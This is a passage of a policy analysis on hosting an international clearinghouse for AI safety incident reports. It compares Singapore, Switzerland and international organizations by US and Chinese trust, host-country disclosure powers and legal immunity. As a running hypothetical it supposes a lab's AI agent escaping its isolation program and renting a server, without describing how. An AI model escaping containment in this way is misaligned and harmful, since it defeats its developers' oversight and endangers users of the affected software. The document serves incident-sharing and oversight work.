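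Wide membership is a more serious objection to the UN than to international organizations in general. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was talking about governing AI, and a clearinghouse that cannot give orders would govern very little. Other countries have a fair claim to its warnings, since a leaky isolation program is as dangerous in Nairobi as in Beijing. They could receive every alert without having a vote on who opens the American lab's file.

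Bloc politics may be the hardest of the three problems. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, would entrench the division of AI politics into two camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the camps overlap. But in a large organization the United States and China would each have an incentive to recruit votes, and a dispute over chips could easily affect the choice of the clearinghouse's director.

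A small board with equal numbers would leave each side fewer votes to win over, but its neutral members would come under heavy pressure from both. The founders could reduce that pressure by limiting the board to appointing the director, approving the budget and changing the rules. The staff would handle each report under the rules already in force. If the American lab's agent escaped during a tariff dispute between Washington and Beijing, the staff could send the Chinese lab its two-line alert without a board vote.

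## How Washington and Beijing regard each candidate

A clearinghouse, however well designed, is useless if Washington or Beijing forbids its labs to send reports. Neither government has said publicly which host it would accept. But both have dealt with Singapore, Switzerland and the main international organizations for decades, and that record is better evidence of which host they would accept than any candidate's claim to be neutral.

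Most of that evidence concerns meetings, which carry little risk. There is less evidence about which countries each government trusts with secrets. It includes each government's record of sharing military technology or confidential industrial data with other countries, and its suspicions about where the other side's spies work.

Some objections would apply to any host. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and that China has accused the United States of trying to build an AI monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, although both have called for cooperation with China on safety. American officials who fear what Chinese labs might learn could block a clearinghouse anywhere. The choice of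 host matters if it adds or removes a reason for either government to refuse.

### Singapore between two AI groups

In December 2025 Singapore was one of nine governments at the first summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Singapore's digital ministry says it sent a senior civil servant at Washington's invitation and agreed to the group's declaration (MDDI, 2025). The declaration is not binding, but Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the group covers AI models as well as chips and minerals, and pushes its members towards coordinated export controls. Beijing can reasonably assume that those controls would mostly affect Chinese companies.

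China has invited Singapore to join WAICO, its new AI organization in Shanghai. On 9 September 2026 Singapore told its parliament that it would consider the invitation alongside its other work with China (MDDI, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a decision since. 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) reported that Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Malaysia and three other countries in the region had signed up to WAICO.

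Washington may make that decision harder. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese groups. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. As Stanciuc explains, Kazakhstan had alarmed American officials by joining both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the text would change first.

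A clearinghouse founded by both powers would not be a Chinese framework, so the letter's argument would not apply to it. But Singapore could still lose standing with one side before the founders asked it to host. If it joined WAICO, American officials might decide that it was moving closer to Beijing. If it declined, Chinese officials would be considering a host that had joined the American group but rejected theirs.

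### Chips and American inspections

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries. The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres abroad. One of its targets was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the rule would exempt Amazon, Microsoft and Google but impose strict licensing on Singaporean operators. Washington was thus more willing to trust American companies in Singapore than local ones.

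Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to American concerns by saying that his government could facilitate US checks on how companies in Singapore used the chips. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation and wanted it to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. He also said that knowing a chip's location was only half of what Washington needed to know, because someone on the other side of the world might be using it (Garekar 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). American officials would probably also worry about who was using a clearinghouse's files, which Chinese analysts would have to read.

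Helberg's praise of Singapore makes an American veto less likely, but it may worry Beijing, because Singapore earned the praise by helping to enforce rules aimed at Chinese companies. A Chinese lab might wonder whether a government that lets American officials check a data centre would also let them check a clearinghouse. The cases differ, because the chips are American products subject to American conditions and a Chinese incident report is not. Still, the United States has strong leverage, since the Commerce Department has said it could impose broader trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of such rules.

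Singapore has been willing to criticize Washington in public. Its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigation into chip servers, despite repeated requests. This is mildly encouraging, since a custodian might one day have to refuse a request from Washington, although complaining about too little American help is easier than refusing an American request.

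### Beijing and the companies that leave

Beijing was evidently not punishing Singapore for belonging to Pax Silica. Wong visited China a few days after the chip rule and met Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The two countries began talks on upgrading their free trade agreement, and the leaders welcomed a joint comparison of their countries' AI rules by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Singapore's regulator, IMDA.

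At the end of the visit, Wong said he wanted Singapore to remain open to American, Chinese and other technology. He gave self-driving cars as an example. Chinese companies are already running trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo is due to start a service there in 2028. But *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that Wong also thought some split might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. A clearinghouse would handle information from the most sensitive part of the industry, so Wong's openness to self-driving cars from both countries is weak evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would trust Singapore to host it.

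The Manus case shows more about Beijing's limits. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In 2025, after an American investment firm led a $75 million funding round, Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI.

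Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds, although Meta was American and Manus was by then Singaporean. Meta complied, and from the beginning of June 2026 it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

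In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since Meta's purchase. It said it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), but did not say which rules or where.

Beijing did not accept that a company had left its control by moving to Singapore. It would probably likewise insist on deciding what Chinese labs could report to the clearinghouse. That would limit the information the clearinghouse received, but it might also make a Chinese veto less likely, because Beijing would have less to fear from the clearinghouse if it controlled what the labs sent.

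As the Manus and Megaspeed cases show, Beijing thinks Chinese companies use Singapore to escape Chinese rules, and Washington thinks they use it to escape American ones. The cases give officials in both capitals a recent reason to look closely at any arrangement that moves AI information through Singapore, although neither complaint is really about the Singaporean government's honesty.

### Would they trust Singapore with secrets?

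The United States trusts Singapore with some valuable secrets. It approved the sale of F-35 stealth fighters to Singapore in 2020, and American warships regularly use a Singaporean naval base. But Washington expects Singapore to keep these secrets from China, whereas a clearinghouse would employ Chinese analysts by design. Washington has not extended the same trust to the most capable AI models. After the June 2026 order restricting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Singapore said it expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping its access to frontier AI (MDDI, 2026).

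American security officials would also remember Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence. Chinese intelligence recruited him while he was a doctoral student at a Singaporean university, and he later used a fake consultancy to find Americans who would write reports for him. His case shows that Chinese intelligence looks for recruits among the kind of people a clearinghouse in Singapore might hire, although he did not steal anything from the Singaporean government.

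China has no comparable record of trusting Singapore with military secrets. The coast guard staff it lends to ReCAAP, the anti-piracy agreement, handle much less sensitive material. China has also put pressure on Singapore over its foreign relations. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan, and Beijing complained about Singapore's military ties with the island. Hong Kong returned the vehicles two months later.

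Both governments might also notice that Singapore wants safety information for itself. In October 2026 its coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI companies for more transparency (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). That is a sensible request from a small country that depends on other people's models, but the founders would still have to make sure that Singapore received its warnings on the same terms as everyone else.

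Washington would probably veto Singapore if investigators found that Singaporean officials had knowingly helped chips reach China, or if Singapore joined WAICO after Washington told it to choose. Neither looks likely now. Beijing would probably refuse if American inspectors could enter the clearinghouse, or if Pax Silica became a binding agreement to share information about Chinese AI. A Chinese veto looks more likely than an American one, but Beijing's warm reception of Wong suggests it would at least negotiate first.

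### Tariffs on Switzerland

In August 2025 Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, compared with 15% for most goods from the European Union. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, had flown to Washington two days earlier and come home without a deal. Trump complained that Americans bought far more from Switzerland than they sold to it. He said in Davos the following January that he had also raised the rate because Keller-Sutter had annoyed him on the phone.

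Swiss business leaders did better when several visited Trump in early November, bringing a Rolex desk clock and an engraved gold bar. Ten days later the two governments announced that the tariff would fall to 15%. They also announced that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States and that the two sides would cooperate on economic security, a term that usually covers export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

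The tariff dispute is poor evidence of whether Washington would trust a Swiss clearinghouse, because it had nothing to do with Switzerland's ability to keep secrets. It matters mainly for Beijing's view of Switzerland. A large tariff led Switzerland to offer major concessions within about three months, and Chinese officials could imagine an American president using the same threat to obtain a clearinghouse file. A headquarters agreement would give Swiss ministers a legal reason to refuse, but it would not compensate Switzerland for exports lost to a tariff.

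China also has some economic leverage over Switzerland. Their free trade agreement, in force since July 2014, was China's first with a country in continental Europe, and in September 2024 the two governments began talks on updating it. China is an important market for Swiss watches, machines and medicines, but a much smaller one than the United States, so Beijing has less leverage than Washington.

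### What each side says about Swiss sanctions

Washington doesn't seem to want Switzerland to be more neutral. American officials welcomed its sanctions on Russia and then asked for more. Joe Biden mentioned Switzerland approvingly in his State of the Union address in March 2022. A year later his ambassador in Bern, Scott Miller, complained in a newspaper there that the Swiss government had frozen too little Russian money.

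Beijing opposes such sanctions in general, but it opened the trade talks two and a half years after Switzerland adopted them. It reacted more sharply in 2022, when Switzerland was considering whether to copy the European Union's sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Shihting, warned publicly that relations would suffer, and Switzerland did not adopt the sanctions. Chinese officials may have concluded that Switzerland listens to warnings, which would make it more acceptable to them. American officials could draw the same conclusion and find it less reassuring.

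Switzerland has since moved a little closer to its Western neighbours. In July 2026 it joined a NATO partnership for buying ammunition (Swissinfo, *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact*, 2026). In August it and Germany again backed sanctions on Russia (Swissinfo, *Switzerland and Germany reaffirm solidarity*, 2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have commented publicly on either step.

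### A hotel beside the runway

As with Singapore, the best evidence that Washington trusts Switzerland with secrets is the F-35, which Switzerland ordered in 2022. The sale also led to the most relevant American complaint, which concerned a small hotel owned by a Chinese family beside the runway at Meiringen, an air base where Switzerland plans to station the aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that American officials had worried about spying and pressed the Swiss to act. Swiss police searched the hotel in 2023, and it closed. Nobody has publicly shown that the family were spies. The episode suggests that Washington would want to assess a clearinghouse's building, neighbours and staff itself before it let American labs use it.

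The Biden administration was also cautious about Switzerland on AI. In January 2025 it named 18 allies whose companies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and left out both Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration cancelled that rule in May, before companies had to comply. Switzerland was not among the five countries in the Commerce Department's November 2026 announcement, so its position on this point is now slightly better than Singapore's.

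There is little evidence that China has comparable trust in Switzerland. Its long record in Geneva consists of meetings, and it never bought encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG.

Washington might veto Switzerland if it thought the Swiss were careless about Chinese espionage. A veto looks unlikely, since the Swiss did act on the hotel and a clearinghouse could let American officials inspect its security in advance. Beijing would probably veto Switzerland if it adopted sanctions on Chinese technology companies, or if evidence emerged of another case like Crypto AG. Such sanctions would most likely follow a crisis over Taiwan, when reports to the clearinghouse would probably have stopped anyway. For now, Beijing seems somewhat less likely to veto Switzerland than Singapore, mainly because Switzerland does not appear to have offered to help American officials check how companies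 on its territory use chips.

### Trump and international organizations

Washington would object more to an international organization than to Singapore or Switzerland. The administration had acted on Trump's opposition to global AI rules well before he repeated it at Shenzhen. In February, the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. A government that opposed a panel of scientists who write public reports would almost certainly refuse to let another UN office hold secrets about American labs.

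Trump's January order to leave 66 bodies was broader. It covered 31 bodies in the UN system, including the climate convention, and 35 others, including a European centre that studies sabotage and disinformation. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month. Several of the smaller bodies in the order had no power to regulate anyone, so a clearinghouse's founders could not assume that a modest mandate would keep the United States from leaving.

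Washington has left some international organizations but stayed in the ITU, the OECD and the IAEA. American officials told the Associated Press in January that they wanted more influence in UN standard-setting bodies where they compete with China, and named the ITU as one example. They have reason to value the ITU, because Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American whom Washington strongly supported, won the 2022 election to succeed Houlin Zhao of China as its head.

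Trump's remarks at Shenzhen also leave some room for a clearinghouse that passes on warnings but can't issue rules. He said that advanced AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and EconoTimes noted that, in China's account of the meeting, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The administration would still have to be persuaded that the clearinghouse would not start issuing rules later, and a UN name would make that harder.

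### China, the UN and the OECD

Beijing's votes have mostly matched its stated preference for the UN. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills. The United States co-sponsored that resolution, and China co-sponsored an American one on safe and trustworthy AI. Both were non-binding, and neither included a request for anyone to hand over information.

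China prefers the UN but has also worked outside it. It put WAICO outside the UN and accepted the two-party alert channel with Washington. Beijing would therefore probably not veto a clearinghouse merely because it was outside the UN. It would object more to having no part in writing the clearinghouse's rules.

China is not a member of the OECD. Although it takes part in some of the organization's work and joined other G20 governments in 2019 in endorsing AI principles that drew on the OECD's own, Beijing would very likely reject an office that answered to the OECD's members. It might accept one with a separate board. China accepts a similar arrangement in the Financial Action Task Force, but that group has never needed access to Chinese AI labs, as a clearinghouse might.

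### A precedent in The Hague

The most encouraging evidence that Washington and Beijing might trust an international organization with secrets comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, to which both have belonged since 1997. Both send it confidential declarations about chemical plants, including commercial ones, and let its inspectors visit. Each government has therefore already agreed to give an international office information about its own industry that it would not give to the other.

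The United States limited this trust when the Senate approved the chemical treaty on the condition that no samples collected by inspectors on American soil leave the country for analysis. Washington would probably want a similar condition for AI, sending summaries to the clearinghouse and keeping the original logs in the United States. The chemical treaty also had a clear purpose that both governments supported, and most of the commercial secrets involved were worth less to a rival state than details of an unreleased AI model.

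Both governments have also acted against people who worked for international organizations. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, during a trip home, and later imprisoned him for bribery. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which it has never joined. Even if a clearinghouse analyst promised to take no orders from any government, Washington or Beijing could still apply pressure through the analyst's family, bank account or passport. Each side would want to know how the organization would respond if the other pressured its staff.

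International organizations therefore have very different prospects. Under Trump, the United States looks almost certain to veto an office beside the UN's AI panel, and China looks very likely to veto an ordinary OECD office. The ITU has a better chance because both governments compete for influence there and neither wants to leave it to the other. Washington might let the ITU write a common form for reporting incidents, but would probably refuse to let it hold the original reports while more than 190 countries had a say in its rules.

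A new treaty body would have fewer obvious opponents. Trump has shown he will found international organizations if he has enough control over them. In January 2026 he launched the Board of Peace, whose charter names him as chairman, and China did not sign. Neither power has joined the other's new organization, so a clearinghouse would need a chair from neither side. The two governments did set up a joint Board of Trade after the May summit, and it first met by video on 13 November, according to Ng. It deals with tariffs and farm goods, and no third party keeps its records.

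Washington would probably veto a new treaty body that could make rules for American companies or admit new members without American consent. Beijing would probably veto one if the United States could control the budget or the choice of director. The founders can address all four objections in the treaty, but they can't use it to change Singapore's place in Pax Silica or Switzerland's exposure to tariffs. The body would still need an office somewhere, and both governments would examine the host country's record as well.

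## What the host's own law could demand and what immunity prevents

A clearinghouse must obey the law of the country where it has its office, unless that country has agreed to make an exception. The labs could open one most quickly by registering a private non-profit body, which would take weeks instead of years. In Switzerland they would probably choose a foundation, and in Singapore a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Neither would have immunity. Either could sign a contract promising to keep the labs' reports secret, but judges and police officers can override such a promise.

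### What an ordinary foundation would have to hand over

In outline, the two countries' statutes give similar powers to similar authorities.

| Who could ask | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | A police sergeant can order anyone to produce documents | A prosecutor can order people to hand over documents, or seize them |
| Civil courts | Can order someone outside a lawsuit to produce documents | Can do the same, with safeguards for trade secrets |
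| Cybersecurity officials | Can demand records about an incident from anyone | Can require operators of important infrastructure to report attacks |
| Security and intelligence | A minister can order any organization to help counter a serious, imminent threat | The intelligence service can secretly search premises or break into computers |
| Regulators | Data protection and charity regulators can ask for records | Data protection and foundation regulators can ask for records |

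Police in Singapore need the least permission. Under the Criminal Procedure Code, a sergeant who considers a document necessary or desirable for an investigation can demand it without a judge's approval. Officers investigating more serious offences can also search computers, in some cases abroad. With the public prosecutor's authority, they can demand decryption keys, and anyone who refuses risks up to three years in prison. Encryption would therefore stop protecting the American lab's report once the clearinghouse's staff had the key they need to read it.

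If the escaped agent had rented its server from a company in Singapore, the police might well suspect a computer crime and ask for the file. The country's Cyber Security Agency could have an even better reason to ask, since it would want to know about a hole in a widely used isolation program before attackers did. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, its officers can question anyone and demand records when they investigate an incident, and in serious cases they can enter premises and seize computers. The clearinghouse could make such demands less likely by sending the agency its alerts promptly, but it would have no legal right to withhold the original file.

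Singapore's Official Secrets Act is less of a threat to the labs' reports, because it mainly protects the government's own information. But an analyst at the clearinghouse might commit an offence by passing a Chinese lab, without permission, a warning that a Singaporean agency had given in confidence. The simplest precaution would be for the clearinghouse to refuse confidential material from the host's government.

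Swiss prosecutors must normally ask for documents before they seize them. The holder can object within three days, and the prosecutors must then seal the papers until a court decides whether they may read them. Since 2024 this protection has applied only to certain kinds of material, such as lawyers' letters and very personal records. It does not cover trade secrets, which limits its value to a clearinghouse.

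A separate Swiss statute governs the surveillance of post and telecommunications. It applies mainly to telecoms companies and, in a lighter form, to online services that carry messages, which might include the clearinghouse's reporting portal. In January 2025 the government proposed rules that would require online services with at least 5,000 users to be able to identify those users. Proton, a Swiss encrypted email company, objected and began moving equipment abroad in response. The final form of the rules is unclear. A portal for a few dozen labs would fall far below the proposed threshold, so the rules matter more for any commercial service the clearinghouse uses to send its messages.

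The Swiss intelligence service has no general power to order a foundation to hand over its files, but it can copy them in secret. To do so, it needs approval first from the Federal Administrative Court and then from the defence minister, who must consult two other ministers. Singapore does not appear to have published a comparable procedure for its services. An ordinary foundation would therefore be somewhat safer in Switzerland, at least on paper. But foreign prosecutors can ask either country to use its powers on their behalf, so the host government might have to demand files in which it has no interest.

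### How immunity works

Immunity from jurisdiction protects a body from lawsuits and from searches and orders by a state's courts and authorities. Inviolability of archives protects its documents and data, wherever they are and whoever stores them. A clearinghouse needs both, because with only the first, a court that could not order the director to hand over data might still order the company that rents it a server to do so.

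Switzerland grants this protection under its *Host State Act* (2007). Singapore uses a colonial-era law, the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* (Singapore Statutes Online). The UN relies on its 1946 Convention on Privileges and Immunities. Countries often write that convention into their own law so that their judges have to apply it, as India did in its *United Nations (Privileges and Immunities) Act, 1947*.

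| | Singapore's 1948 Act | Swiss Host State Act | 1946 UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies it covers | Those to which Singapore and a foreign government belong, plus any on a minister's list | 13 kinds, including treaty secretariats and "international institutions" | The UN itself |
| Who grants protection | The President, by order | The Federal Council, usually by agreement | States, by joining the convention |
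| Archives | Same inviolability as an ambassador's | Inviolability of archives, documents and correspondence | All documents the UN owns or holds, anywhere |
| Who can waive it | Depends on the order | Depends mostly on the agreement | The UN; for most staff, the secretary-general |
| Claims by outsiders | No rule | The body must offer a way to settle them | The UN must offer a way to settle them |
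| How it can end | A new order; withdrawal from nationals of a country that treats Singaporeans worse | A fixed term; revocation after abuse | Binds the host while it belongs to the UN |

The two national laws only limit what each government may grant. A separate document for each body sets out the details, so its wording matters a great deal. In Switzerland this is normally a headquarters agreement that the body negotiates with the Swiss Federal Council, which must first consult the canton. In Singapore it is an order that the President makes, in practice on the cabinet's advice, often to carry out an agreement with the body. A new office inside the UN would avoid most of this negotiation.

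#### What counts as the archive

The UN convention protects documents "belonging to it or held by it". The words "held by it" are important for a clearinghouse because the American lab would probably insist on keeping ownership of its report.

A document may lose its protection when it leaves the archive. In 1985 the International Tin Council, a group of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable, ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors wanted to use its papers in the English courts. In 1988 the House of Lords ruled that papers lost their protection if the council's officials had been authorized to give them to outsiders and had done so, but not if someone had leaked them without authority. The ruling does not bind judges in Singapore or Switzerland, although Singaporean judges often consider English cases. If the host's judges followed it, the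 edited report would lose its protection when it reached the Chinese lab, but the original would keep it.

#### Data on a rented server

Diplomats wrote most of the older rules for paper records. Singapore addressed digital data directly in 2020, when the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, opened a technology centre there. The Government Gazette's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020* protects the bank's property from search and seizure "wherever located, by whomsoever held and in whatever format". This expressly includes property that others hold on the bank's instructions. A second order, the *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020* on Singapore Statutes Online, makes the bank's archives, including electronic data, inviolable. If a clearinghouse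 had the same two orders, police in Singapore could not lawfully seize its files, even from a server it rented from a company there.

Some bodies in Singapore have weaker terms. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which watches for financial crises in East Asia, has inviolable archives under the *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office) Order 2016*. But that order covers documents "belonging to or held by" AMRO and does not mention contractors. An order for the UN Development Programme's office covers documents that others hold, but only if the documents are in Singapore. Both orders are on Singapore Statutes Online.

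Even "wherever located" has a limit, since Singapore can bind only its own courts and officials. An American judge has no duty to obey an order by Singapore's president. Inside Singapore, the protection could fail in practice because the police would serve their demand on the server company, whose staff might not know that the data belonged to a privileged body, or might comply before asking. The clearinghouse should use separate, labelled machines, require the company to refer every demand to it, and encrypt the files with keys that the company never has.

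#### Waiver and exceptions

A waiver is a body's decision to give up its immunity in a particular case. Under Singapore's order for the BIS, only an express waiver counts, so the bank cannot lose its immunity by accident, for example by answering a judge's letter. Staff immunities are slightly weaker, because the general manager is supposed to waive them if they impede the course of justice and waiving them would not harm the bank's interests. But the general manager judges both points, so the bank can still refuse.

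Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), staff have immunities for the institution's benefit, not their own, so an analyst under pressure from her home country could not waive hers privately. The founders still have to decide who in the institution can. If the director could waive immunity alone, everyone who wanted the American lab's file would pressure the director. Requiring the consent of the lab that sent the report, and perhaps of both governments, would be safer.

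Exceptions to immunity could expose the clearinghouse's files. Officials may enter the Singapore offices of the BIS without asking permission in a fire or "any other emergency requiring immediate action". This is sensible for a bank, but some of a clearinghouse's files would concern emergencies, and an official could argue that an escaped AI agent was an emergency that justified entry. The order granting the clearinghouse its immunities should limit the exception to physical dangers in the building. INTERPOL, the international police organization, seems to have accepted a broader exception for its complex in Singapore. According to Legal Wires, the government can take measures there for national security, which could easily include reading a file about a dangerous model.

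Singapore's treatment of staff also varies. The BIS order protects all the centre's personnel from lawsuits over their official work, whatever their nationality. AMRO's 2016 order denies most of its extra immunities to Singaporean citizens and permanent residents, and a clearinghouse would want to employ people from both groups. The 1948 Act also requires the President to publish the names of the senior people who receive the fullest immunities. A list of ordinary staff is optional, and the founders should ask Singapore not to make one, since foreign intelligence services would find a list of the clearinghouse's analysts very useful.

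#### If the host breaks its promise

The UN has the clearest remedy. If a state disputes the UN's immunity, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept as decisive. It did so after companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, over remarks in a magazine interview. The Malaysian courts let the case go ahead although the secretary-general had said that Cumaraswamy was immune. The International Court found in the UN's favour in 1999, more than two years after the first lawsuit. China excluded this procedure when it joined the convention, but in a dispute with a host, what matters is whether the host excluded it, and neither Singapore nor Switzerland appears to have done so.

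Swiss headquarters agreements usually provide for a panel of three arbitrators, and the founders could ask Singapore for the same. Arbitration might produce an apology or some money, but it could not undo the disclosure once an official had read the American lab's report. Immunity also does not stop spies, because they are already willing to break the law.

A host can also let its headquarters agreement expire. The agreement for ReCAAP's information centre lasts only from April 2022 to the end of March 2027, according to *Singapore to Host the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport. Renewal may be routine for such a well-established centre. But a clearinghouse with a fixed-term agreement would be most vulnerable in the last months of the term, when the host could ask for a favour in return for renewal. The agreement should protect existing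 files permanently, even if the clearinghouse has to leave.

The date on which immunity begins also needs care. Singapore signed an agreement with the UN Development Programme in September 2012, and its *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (United Nations Development Programme) Order 2020*, on Singapore Statutes Online, took effect retroactively from the date of signing. A retroactive order would be little help to a lab if a court had already obtained its report.

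### Can labs found a privileged body?

In Singapore, the normal route to immunity is open only to organizations whose members include Singapore's government and at least one foreign government. A body with only the United States and China as members would not qualify, even if a treaty established it. Singapore would have to join, or the responsible minister would have to put the body on a special list, which requires only a notice in the government gazette.

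The list is short and contains the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the BIS and, since January 2025, the OECD. Singapore added the OECD in the same month that it set out immunities for a new centre of the International Energy Agency, which is part of the OECD's system. The *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (IEA Regional Cooperation Centre) Order 2025*, on Singapore Statutes Online, covers staff on loan from the agency's member and association countries. The United States is a member and China is an association country, so Singapore already has rules that cover officials on loan from both.

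The 1948 Act doesn't expressly limit the list to bodies that states founded, so in theory the minister could add one that Anthropic and Alibaba had set up. But the Act forbids the President to give any person more immunity than an international agreement requires. Without an agreement between governments, the clearinghouse's analysts would probably get none, so a court could summon them to describe a report that it could not seize. The Government Gazette's *Revised Edition of the Laws (Section 17(2)) Order 2026* lists 27 immunity orders under the Act, and none appears to be for a body that companies founded.

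Swiss law is more explicit. International non-governmental organizations can get money and practical help from the government, but they cannot have immunity. A clearinghouse founded and controlled only by labs would almost certainly fall into this group, however important its work.

The clearinghouse could leave the group in two ways. A treaty between the United States and China could assign it specific tasks, which would make it a treaty secretariat. Or it could become a "quasi-governmental" organization, which would require more than half of its members to be states or public bodies. A third category, for other international bodies, is open only in exceptional cases and requires wide international recognition, which a new clearinghouse would not have.

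The most promising category is the "international institution". To qualify, a body must be structured like an intergovernmental organization, do work that normally belongs to governments, and be formally recognized, for example in a treaty or in a policy document that a group of states has adopted. A joint statement from an American–Chinese summit might be enough, if the Federal Council accepted two states as a group. The founders would need both presidents to name the clearinghouse in writing, though not in a treaty, and would probably have to give governments seats on its board.

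#### From foundation to privileged institution

Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, took this route. Governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation launched it in 2000 as an alliance, and UNICEF housed its secretariat in Geneva. At the start of 2009 the secretariat left UNICEF and became part of an independent Swiss foundation. That June the Federal Council recognized Gavi as an international institution and signed a headquarters agreement with it. Gavi was the first body to gain that status under the Host State Act.

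A body can begin under private law and obtain immunity later, as Gavi did with companies and a private donor among its founders. But by then Gavi was nine years old and had a record of vaccinating children that governments were keen to support, and governments and UN agencies held about half the seats on its board. A clearinghouse would have no record when it asked for immunity. It could start temporarily as an ordinary foundation, using invented reports and harmless alerts, while its founders negotiated for immunity.

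Singapore has a similar example in AMRO. China, Japan, South Korea and the ten ASEAN countries set it up there in 2011 as a company, because that was faster than a treaty. They signed a treaty in 2014, and AMRO became an international organization in February 2016. For almost five years it did sensitive work on its members' economies without that status. All its founders were governments, so it is not a precedent for a body founded by labs.

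The labs could also leave the operator private and ask governments to protect only the data. An aviation treaty did this for the International Registry in Dublin, where banks and leasing companies record their claims on aircraft. A private company, Aviareto, runs the registry. The treaty, reproduced in South Africa's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act, 2007*, makes the registry's "documents, data bases and archives" immune from seizure and other legal process. Only the supervisory authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization, may waive this protection. People with a claim against the registry can still get the documents they need to pursue it.

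The United States and China have both joined this treaty, so they have already agreed that courts should not seize a private company's database in a third country. But anyone can search the registry, and its contents are far less tempting to seize than a frontier lab's logs. The clearinghouse's founders could copy the clause, but they would still need a treaty that contains it.

#### The APEC Secretariat

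The APEC Secretariat is the best evidence that Singapore can give legal protection to a body that serves both the United States and China. APEC's 21 Pacific Rim member economies agreed in 1992 to locate a secretariat in Singapore, which later built it a headquarters (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opening of APEC Secretariat Building*). The secretariat opened in February 1993 and now has more than 70 staff from the member economies (APEC, *Careers*). Singapore made the secretariat's immunity order in 1993 as well.

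APEC has no founding treaty. Singapore could still protect its secretariat because Singapore and several foreign governments were members, which was all the 1948 Act required. A clearinghouse could use the same route if Singapore joined the United States and China as a member. Singapore would then have a say in the rules, and the other two might want to limit its say to matters such as the building and the budget.

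Until 2009, the job of heading APEC's secretariat went each year to someone from that year's host economy. Since 2010, APEC has appointed the head for a three-year term. A clearinghouse would need the longer term, because a director who served only one year would barely have time to learn which labs to trust.

APEC's secretariat has served both powers for more than thirty years, apparently without either accusing Singapore of interfering with it. But it manages over 250 projects and publishes information about them. It has little that either government would want to steal from the other, so its immunity has probably never been seriously tested.

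### Data embassies

A clearinghouse could keep its office in one country and its servers in another under separate protection. Estonia does something similar with its own records. After cyberattacks in 2007, Estonian officials looked for a way to keep the state running if they lost control of the computers at home. They could store backups abroad, but a foreign court or police force might seize them. The Vienna Convention protects embassy archives, but it was unclear whether that protection would extend to servers in a rented room.

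In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty to set up what is known as a data embassy. Luxembourg provides space in a secure, state-run data centre, and Estonia owns and manages the equipment and data inside it. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's permission, and its courts may not order a search or seizure there. Estonia planned to use it to store copies of ten important databases, including the land and population registers.

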